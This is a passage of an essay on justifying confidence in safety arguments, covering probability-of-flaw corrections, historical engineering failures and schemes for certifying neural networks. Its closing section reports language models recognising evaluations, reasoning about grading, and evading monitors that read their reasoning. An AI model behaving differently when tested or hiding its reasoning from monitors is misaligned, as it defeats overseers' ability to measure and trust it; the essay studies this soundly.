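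Cohen graded a hypothesis by the kinds of circumstance in which it had held. Researchers list the *n* variables most likely to expose a false hypothesis in their field, starting with the most likely, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes every test up to the *i*th has the grade *i*|*n*. On this scale, breaking thirty more joints in the same warm laboratory adds nothing, whereas a first test in the cold can raise the grade. But researchers need experience of the field to choose and order the variables, so this method too starts from accepted knowledge.

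Cohen's grades are ranks, like places in a race, so adding them makes no sense. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute adapted his notation to safety cases, but used it to count defeaters. If engineers have identified four and eliminated three, the claim has a confidence of 3|4. Graydon objects that defeaters differ too much in importance to be counted this way. The serious doubt that somebody tested the wrong version of the software counts the same as the silly doubt that a random memory error changed the wording of the test report. The total also depends on how people divide up their doubts, and in one of Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's own examples, the same evidence gives either 1|2 or 3|4. They reply that developers would leave out trivial defeaters and should concentrate on the doubts that remain. Graydon allows that the count may turn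 out to be useful, but has seen no study showing that it is.

Ordinary probabilities have not solved the problem either. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument, and constructed cases in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce. In one case, with good evidence about all 21 hazards, the main safety claim scores 0.80 out of 1. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, and the argument was still acceptable by the technique's standard. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, and the score dropped to 0.08.

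Another technique gave 90 percent confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9 percent confident that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86 percent when the assessor was only 0.1 percent confident. Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that typical analysts get trustworthy answers from the mathematics, and that people may trust a bad argument because it produces a precise number. They do not claim that the mathematics itself is wrong. The proposers' tests of the twelve techniques resemble Roxanne's checks on her gauge, since they mostly showed that the techniques gave plausible answers in an example or two.

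### Where the argument stops

Another option is to justify confidence with a written argument. Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that every important step in a safety argument should have its own *confidence argument*, as Graydon explains. This is meant to show that the step has credible support, that somebody has looked for its weaknesses, and that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. These claims need evidence too, such as the reviewers' qualifications and the records of their meetings. A sceptical regulator can then ask how much confidence that evidence deserves.

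The same regress occurs within the original argument. In *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, Graydon and Holloway (2015) observe that further argument could replace any item of evidence. For example, an engineer may cite a laboratory report that a joint held at 400 MPa. If somebody questions the report, she can argue that the testing machine was accurate and cite its calibration certificate. If they question the certificate too, she can describe the weights that the technicians used, and eventually the physics of weighing. Graydon and Holloway find that theories of informal argument offer no clear guidance on when to cite evidence and when to argue further. NASA researchers returned to the problem in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023).

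In practice, people decide when to stop raising doubts. In the notation of Goodenough and his colleagues, the writer ends a line of doubt by marking it "OK", because the inference is true by logic alone, or "assumed OK", because "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". Nearly every line of doubt about the physical world must end in the second way. A reviewer may challenge any such mark, and the writer must then extend the argument. Rushby likewise calls the final decision to accept a case a purely human judgement. He recommends modelling new cases on methods with a good record, and notes that by 2020 no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software developed to the highest level of the industry's guidelines. That record is a sound reason to prefer those methods, but relying on it is inductive reasoning.

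Graydon and Holloway point to the law as a field with its own practical rules for evidence. Miller gives a Popperian account of how courts manage without ultimate foundations. In his view, a prosecutor need not justify every premise, but only present a case that withstands the defence's challenges. Testimony has to survive cross-examination, and everyone accepts common-sense generalisations until someone contests them. A safety case works in much the same way, with the reviewers as the defence. They will normally leave Hooke's law unchallenged because they have no specific reason to doubt it.

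A court can reopen a case when new evidence appears, and a scientist can easily drop a refuted hypothesis. Miller acknowledges that practical mistakes are harder to undo, so he favours proposals whose unwanted consequences people can reverse. This suggests that a certifier should pursue her doubts further when a mistake would be harder to reverse. If she wrongly marks a doubt "assumed OK" for a pump with a spare, somebody will have to repair the pump, but the same mistake about a dam above a town may kill thousands of people before anyone can revise the argument.

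## Whether a safety figure can include the chance that an accepted law is wrong

Every doubt that engineers mark "assumed OK" has some chance of being well founded. If they could estimate that chance, they could include it in the safety figure like any other risk. That would weaken the radical view that nobody can express the fallibility of a method for choosing laws in the terms engineers use for bridges and pumps.

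Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing this. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of disaster *if* the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even a flawed argument would leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

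P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower, so a flawed argument has far more room to understate the risk than to overstate it. For larger risks the correction hardly matters, and might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend it for risks that have a tiny calculated probability but enormous consequences. The correction can also matter for the steel joint. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ordinary law is wrong, and 24 percent of the joints would fail in that case, the failure probability rises from 0.0002 to about 0.00044.

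### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theories (T), the model that applies them to the case (M) and the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

They require theories and models only to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, rather than strictly true. Newton's mechanics is adequate for bridges but not for the electrons in an atom. In the steel joint calculation, Hooke's law belongs to the theory, while the bell curve and the independence of load and strength belong to the model. If the engineer gives the three parts probabilities of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999, her argument has about a 1.1 percent chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model.

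Mistakes in calculation are common even when lives or fortunes depend on the answer. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, so Ord and colleagues think it is not unreasonable to estimate that risk analysts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a simple calculation wrong.

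Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate, based on the flow of heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling mistake, because the accepted theory now includes it. So whether an error counts as a theory error or a modelling error depends partly on what physicists accept at the time.

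### A machine that might destroy the Earth

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN was about to start near Geneva. Some critics feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. People had similar worries about an earlier American collider at Brookhaven, which they thought might produce "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause such collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

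One influential analysis used about thirty steps to put the risk from strange matter at Brookhaven below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the bound it was meant to establish.

The Brookhaven argument did turn out to have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even in a universe where most planets are destroyed this way, everyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that happened to survive. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so P(X | not A) was apparently very small in this case.

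Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments to assess the risk from black holes at CERN. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and the evidence from cosmic rays would then apply to them. If this failed too, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number like that can describe the risk only if the argument is sound, because the chance of a flaw in any human argument is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

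Ord and colleagues then calculated how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, P(X | not A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before the machine started.

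They called these numbers illustrative. A physicist could fairly reply that most flaws in a safety argument would leave the Earth unharmed, but that is an estimate of P(X | not A) and needs its own justification. The collider has since run without a catastrophe, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning nobody could have observed one.

### A bomb twice as powerful as predicted

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). Fallout overexposed about 665 Marshall Islanders to radiation, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014).

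The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. Hansen (1998), in *A Hindenburg in the Bomb Bay*, writes that the designers believed until the test that only the other isotope, lithium-6, could be used efficiently as fuel. Ord and colleagues adopted the usual explanation. It also appears in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article that discusses whether the collider's safety argument might be as flawed as the bomb calculation.

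*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) concludes that the explanation is false. It had looked plausible because physicists' estimate of how readily fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But in modern simulations at Los Alamos, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a check at the Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other defect in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how the materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

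The prediction was still wrong by a factor of about two, so the test remains a fair example of a flawed argument. It also shows that people can misdiagnose a flaw for decades, even when they know there is one.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for a US defence agency, adds that the yield was not a complete surprise. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons, "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". (The Nuclear Weapon Archive, on which Ord and colleagues relied, gives a maximum of 8 megatons.) The task force's rule was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure to plan the distances for aircraft.

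The planners thus allowed for an error in the yield without giving it a probability, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives that day. It did not protect the islanders, whose atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because the size of the mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of similar size.

### A fuselage that was supposed to flap

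On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the roof tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. The straps were supposed to stop a running crack and make the panel flap open, which would let the air out gently and be obvious to everyone. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, tests and the fleet's record "had seemed to validate this assumption".

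The engineers had imagined one growing crack. On this aircraft, which had made 89,680 flights, salt water and poor bonding had loosened the joints between the sheets of metal, and small cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivets. These cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times without producing major cracks, but Downer relates that in this test Boeing treated the number of cycles as the limiting factor and left out other things that mattered on flight 243.

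Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a logical, well-founded belief that was wrong. He contrasts it with the *normal accidents* described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which trivial faults combine by bad luck. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves and a warning light hidden behind a tag helped cause a partial meltdown. Normal accidents seldom recur in the same form and teach engineers little about their theories, whereas epistemic accidents are likely to recur until somebody corrects the belief. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

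His example is less clear-cut than he suggests. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* attributes the accident to the airline's maintenance programme. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. By 1987 they had also found fatigue cracks at several joints, including the right-side counterpart of the joint that failed on the left side of flight 243. But the FAA had ordered inspections only at a different pair of joints. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded and told nobody. Better inspection would probably have prevented the accident. But a special inspection programme had excluded the fuselage skin because of the belief that a tear would be harmless and obvious, so the wrong belief and the poor maintenance were not independent.

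As far as anyone knows, no fundamental law failed at Bikini or over Hawaii. The physics of metal fatigue explains how small cracks join up. The generalisation that failed over Hawaii was a more modest one about how a torn panel behaves, but engineers had accepted it too on finite evidence and used it in their safety argument.

### Counting melted cores

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where we can compare a calculated risk of catastrophe with what happened. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the probability of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, which at that rate would produce about 0.7 meltdowns. At least five occurred, counting only the best-known cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

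How badly the prediction failed depends on what we count. With an expected number of 0.7, the chance of five or more melted cores is only about 1 in 1,000 if cores melt independently, but one tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead, the chance of at least the three that occurred is about 4 percent. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the American study did not cover, raises the chance to about 16 percent. Including partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors would make the prediction look worse. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the old record may exaggerate the danger today. The record suggests that the 1975 figure was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but we cannot use it to derive a value of P(not A) that everybody would accept.

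### Where the chance of a flaw comes from

Ord and colleagues base their rough estimate of P(not A) on retractions. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Retraction rates give a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The rate in physics may also differ from that in medicine.

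Another source is expert judgement, but Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains why it is weak here. People become expert by seeing many cases and learning how each turned out. An engineer who says that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have known many products that convincingly achieved this, and nobody has. Experts are fairly good at spotting errors of a kind they have met before, but they find omissions difficult. Strigini considers it more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will miss a very demanding target, since the expert may have seen that happen. Expert judgement of safety arguments has the same weakness, because few people have examined a thousand of them and later learned which were sound.

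Even a good record of past errors omits any error that present methods cannot detect. Scientists judged Kelvin's estimate wrong by using later physics, and Los Alamos rejected the lithium-7 story by using later computer codes. The omission does little harm when the question is about one law, because scientists can check that law against the rest of science. An engineer can reasonably ask how often formulas like hers have failed outside the range where people tested them, and use the answer to estimate P(not A).

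She cannot estimate the fallibility of the whole selection method this way, because she already relies on that method when she applies a past error rate to next year. Ord and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they say that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because doing so would take a further argument.

They do apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk in the first example is then

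0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The calculation assumes that if they are wrong, the report's own figure is right. It does not cover the possibility that both are wrong.

A rough value of P(not A) is therefore more useful for discrediting a figure than for replacing it. Almost any plausible value is enough to show that claiming a risk of one in a billion is overconfident. To support a risk that low, analysts need a second argument that would hold if the first failed, as Giddings and Mangano tried to provide. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if 1 in 100 of the flaws in the first argument also affects the second, that chance rises to about 11 in a million. Arguments that rely on the same physics probably share more than 1 in 100 of their flaws.

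The second part of the radical view therefore holds only in a weaker form. Engineers can estimate, however roughly, the chance that a single law, model or argument is wrong and state it in the same units as any other risk, but they have no such figure for the method they use to judge them all.

### Reporting a range

If nobody knows these probabilities, an analyst can decline to supply them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) proposes that researchers report everything that follows from the data and assumptions they can defend, even if the result is a wide range. A quantity is *partially identified* if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value, no matter how much more data of the same kind researchers collect.

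His basic example is missing data. Suppose that two thirds of bridge owners report on cracks, and 6 percent of those have found some. Among the owners who don't reply, anywhere from none to all might have cracked bridges. The overall proportion of owners with cracked bridges is then between 4 percent (⅔ × 0.06) and about 37 percent (4 percent plus ⅓). The width of this range is the proportion of missing answers. An analyst could get a single figure by assuming that the silent owners resemble the others, but under Manski's *law of decreasing credibility*, stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. By *credibility* he means how far people believe an assumption.

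Ord and colleagues' formula has the same structure. An analyst who accepts the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw but refuses to guess how likely disaster would be in that case must let that probability, P(X | not A), lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The overall risk of disaster then lies between about one in a billion and one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues' answer of one in a million depends entirely on their guess for P(X | not A).

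A modest assumption can narrow a range. In an example of Manski's, the records of three doctors give different ranges for their patients' chance of survival: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If we assume the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Choosing without picking a theory

An engineer still has to decide what to do about the bridge. Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which does not require a probability for each theory. The *regret* of a choice under a theory is how much worse its outcome would be than the best choice's if that theory were true. The engineer finds the largest regret of each choice across the theories and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

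Suppose that inspectors find corrosion in the joints of a bridge, and that two theories fit the evidence. On one the corrosion has stopped, and on the other it will spread. The losses, in millions of dollars, include both the cost of the work and the expected harm:

| Choice | Loss if corrosion has stopped | Loss if it spreads | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the joints alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
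| Monitor them and limit traffic | 10 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Strengthen them now | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the corrosion spreads, strengthening is best and costs 25, so leaving the joints alone has a regret of 100 − 25 = 75. Minimax regret favours monitoring. Minimising the largest possible loss, a more cautious rule, favours strengthening. Someone who could give the second theory a probability would leave the joints alone if it was below 1 in 7, monitor them if it was between 1 in 7 and 1 in 2, and strengthen them if it was higher.

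An authority with many such bridges could also divide them among the options. If the only options were to leave a bridge as it is or strengthen it, the authority would minimise its largest regret by strengthening three quarters of the bridges, which reduces that regret to about 19 per bridge. Manski and two colleagues have used minimax regret for climate policy, where several dozen groups run different models and nobody can say which is best.

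The result depends on which theories are on the list, and even a theory nobody believes can change it. If we add the theory that all steel weakens at midnight, with losses of 1,000 for leaving the joints, 600 for monitoring them and 25 for strengthening them, the rule switches to strengthening, which then has the smallest maximum regret. If we also add a theory that newly strengthened joints shatter at midnight, with losses of 0 for leaving the joints, 10 for monitoring them and 1,000 for strengthening them, the rule switches back to monitoring.

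Ord and colleagues face a similar objection, that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer doesn't work for minimax regret, which ignores how likely the theories are, so Manski has to keep far-fetched theories off the list.

Manski says that the list should contain the credible theories, but he doubts that anyone can define "credible". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". On Goodman's puzzle, he says that a scientist might reasonably believe that green things will stay green if she knows what colour is physically and assumes that physical properties are stable. The same reasoning would also rule out the midnight law of steel, but it relies on accepted physics and on the stability that the rival engineer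 denies. Manski's method thus lets a certifier avoid choosing among the theories on the list, but she still needs a way to decide which theories belong on it.

Decision theory also leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of, as Manski acknowledges. A list of every theory of the Earth's heat known in Kelvin's day would not have included radioactivity. The formula of Ord and colleagues allows for such omissions because "not A" covers every flaw, including those nobody has imagined, but Kelvin would have had to guess the probability of "not A".

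## Whether AI systems can be certified without laws that describe them

An engineer who checks a steel joint knows which theories her figure relies on, even if she cannot say how likely they are to be wrong. Anyone who doubts Hooke's law or the bell curve can look for evidence against it. Someone certifying a deep neural network has much less to examine. The network uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as "pedestrian". A training program, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

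Anyone who has a deep network's weights can repeat every multiplication, but nobody has a shorter description, comparable to Hooke's law, that predicts how the network will treat photographs it has never processed. Grote, Genin and Sullivan write in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains why and when deep networks do well on new data. Statistical learning theory gives guarantees only for limited sets of rules, and developers of deep networks usually search sets with no useful limit. A network trained on pure noise will fit it closely and then fail on the next batch.

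Certifiers therefore have to rely on tests, but the lack of a law also makes those tests harder to interpret. Engineers testing a jet engine can ignore its paint because of accepted physics, but they can't dismiss colour so easily when testing a network that recognises vehicles. Researchers have altered images in ways no human can see and made networks misclassify them with more than 99 percent confidence.

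Someone who thinks safety figures exist only relative to accepted laws can ask what a network's figure could be relative to. An opponent who thinks reliability is a fact can reply that the network, like a pump, will fail at some rate in use whether or not anybody has a law for it. But to estimate that rate from tests, the certifier needs a reason to think the tested photographs resemble future ones in the respects that affect the network's output, and she does not know what those respects are.

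### Three philosophers on trusting a network

In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, suggesting that the first result was not an artifact of the method. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) uses the case to argue that accuracy alone does not justify believing a network's outputs.

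Durán defends *computational reliabilism*, which adapts Goldman's theory of justified belief to computers. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it, even if she cannot follow the calculation. To find out whether a system is reliable, she looks for *reliability indicators*, of which Durán describes three types:

- **Technical performance:** how accurate the system is, how developers tested it and how it handles errors.
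- **Scientific practice:** whether it makes proper use of established concepts and theories, and whether competent people built it.
- **Social assessment:** whether other researchers have debated and replicated the results and found them consistent with what else they know.

Wu and Zhang's network does well on the first type and badly on the second. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network did not take into account. Durán also cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses. Its software was poorly tested and gave cryptic error messages, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism. People therefore had signs that it was unreliable without having to trace each step of the program.

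Scorzato thinks that a certifier needs to know more about the network itself, but doesn't need to follow every step. A few equations determine an entire weather simulation, and meteorologists can examine those equations even though few people could reproduce the calculation by hand. For a deep network, nobody knows which details matter. Training from different random weights can produce networks that behave differently, so Scorzato counts the starting weights among the model's assumptions. By his rough estimate, the assumptions of a typical scientific model fit into 100 to 10,000 characters. A billion weights, written out at four digits each, would take four billion characters.

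One could object that a training script and a random seed (the number from which a computer generates the starting weights) reproduce the network in a few thousand characters. Scorzato does not count the training data as assumptions, and his definition of complexity uses the shortest available formulation, so the objection seems to weaken his count. His practical worry remains, because nobody can tell from the seed whether a neighbouring seed would have produced a network that brakes too late.

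He adds two differences that do not depend on counting characters. First, Hooke's law applies to small strains, so an engineer can measure a strain and not use the law if the strain is too large. Developers can seldom set such a limit for a network, because they do not know which features it responds to. Second, engineers use the same stiffness for steel in bridges, springs and testing machines, so an error in one use is likely to cause problems in the others. When developers retrain a network for a new task, they let its weights change freely, so its success at the old task is little evidence that it will succeed at the new one.

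The third philosopher, Duede (2022), concludes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone does not justify believing that a network is reliable. The general record of deep learning is weak evidence because researchers seldom report their failed attempts. A network's own results on test data are better evidence, but training often produces many networks that score equally well on tests and behave very differently in use. Rare events can also be more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set may contain too few of them.

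He then considers whether people could trust networks as they trust instruments or experts. Galileo could not explain how his telescope's lenses magnified, but he was justified in trusting it because a stable physical process connected the image with the object, and he could find its limits by trial. A computer simulation needs no such process, but its users know the principles behind its procedure. A network has neither such a process nor a procedure whose principles its users know. As for experts, a physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others checked the proof. Those are good reasons only because somebody has examined the proof, and nobody can examine a network's reasons in this way, if it has any.

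This is a problem for Durán's third type of indicator, a community's approval, which may add little if nobody has examined the grounds for a network's outputs. Grote and colleagues raise a related worry, that computational reliabilism presupposes a field with settled standards for using such systems. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. Durán's comparison with a microscope also supports his critics, since he attributes part of a microscope's reliability to the laws of optics used in its design.

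Durán concedes that no indicator guarantees reliability and that he has no complete answer for when indicators conflict. His position is closest to what regulators already do, because Western aviation authorities also rely on good practice more than on statistics. But their list of good practices is supported by decades of flights. Duede believes that scientists can be justified in trusting networks. He expects the justification to come partly from experiments on the networks themselves, though he thinks today's techniques are immature.

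The three disagree least where somebody can check the output independently. In Durán's main example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Doctors could then test it on patients, and the result of a trial does not depend on how reliable the search was. Scorzato makes the same exception for networks that only propose candidates. There is no time for such a check when a car has to brake within a second.

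### A certificate for automatic brakes

An emergency braking system is the example that Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, use to explain a scheme for certifying networks without looking inside them. The scheme, published in April 2026, has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets two quantities:

- δ, the highest failure probability that it will accept
- ε, the range of disturbances under which the system must keep working, such as glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise

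Levy and Perl say that no engineer can derive δ, because it expresses how much risk a society will tolerate, as a speed limit does. For the brakes they borrow aviation's one failure in a billion hours. The authority can divide this budget among the disturbances by requiring

ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + … ≤ δ

where ω is how often each disturbance occurs and *P* is the chance of failure when it does. Suppose that glare affects 5 percent of driving hours and the chance of failure is then 10⁻⁸, that scratches affect 1 percent with a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and that noise is always present with a chance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just within the budget. A disturbance that nobody has listed, such as snow on the lens, contributes nothing to the sum however dangerous it is.

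In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure probabilities with two statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA. For each photograph of a pedestrian that the network classifies correctly, RoMA works like this:

1. Make many slightly disturbed copies of the photograph, all within ε.
2. Run them through the network and record its confidence in the most plausible *wrong* answer for each copy.
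3. Test whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation that may bring them closer to one, and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that the wrong answer's score crosses a set threshold.

gRoMA averages the results over many photographs and adds an error margin. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ.

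The bell curve thus serves some of the same purpose as Hooke's law does for steel. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the mean. A thousand disturbed copies have only about a 3 percent chance of including a score beyond four standard deviations, so the test in step 3 can hardly check the curve at six. Without the curve, the best general guarantee at six standard deviations is a failure probability of at most 1/(1 + 36), or about 3 in 100. Assuming the curve lowers that figure by a factor of 27 million, compared with about 300 for the steel joint.

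Levy and Perl compared RoMA's estimates with exact calculations, which are feasible only for small networks. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In an earlier paper, Levy and two colleagues simulated typing errors in text. The scores often did not follow a bell curve, yet one estimate was 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent. This is impressive for a quick method, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the failure probability allowed for the brakes.

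The error margin causes a further difficulty. gRoMA uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, by which the average of *n* independent results between 0 and 1 understates the true average by more than *t* with a probability of at most e^(−2*nt*²). To support δ = 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence, *t* can be at most 10⁻⁹, even if the measured failure rate is zero. The developer then needs

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

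photographs. At a million a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate *n* in advance, and that Hoeffding's inequality is notoriously cautious. A developer who simply tested random photographs and counted failures would need about 4.6 billion without a failure. She would also have to convert a rate per photograph into a rate per hour, and successive frames from one camera are far from independent.

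They acknowledge many of the scheme's weaknesses. RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools with no industrial record. An authority might choose an ε that omits the real hazards. The guarantee fails if the scores do not follow a bell curve and no nearby set of disturbances restores it. Random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors, so an unsafe system can pass. The certificate does not cover inputs outside ε, and it lapses if conditions change. The braking example is a demonstration on paper, and certifying a real system remains future work.

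One limitation they do not list is that gRoMA starts from photographs the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in perfect conditions never enters the average. The scheme's main strength is its first stage, which would make an authority state publicly how many failures it accepts and under which conditions, so that anyone could repeat the test and challenge the result.

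### When the system recognises the test

Every scheme of this kind assumes that behaviour in tests represents behaviour in use. Grote and colleagues give examples where it does not. A medical neural network may learn to diagnose disease from notes that doctors wrote in the margins of images, then fail at a hospital where doctors don't write them. Early symptoms of COVID-19 became less reliable signs of infection as the virus changed. A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when governments impose lockdowns based on an epidemic forecast.

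Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can be sensitive to details that people would ignore. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly changing the format of a harmful request, but not its meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A tester who used only one format could easily approve a model that users would find unsafe.

A more unusual problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a steel bar behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. This problem is older than language models. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could behave this way without anyone intending it.

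Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. It responded, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for another leading model, discussed *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Six days later, OpenAI added the caution that "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

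In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous version had. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such evasion makes it harder to measure how often a model recognises a test, because evaluators rely largely on its reasoning to find out.

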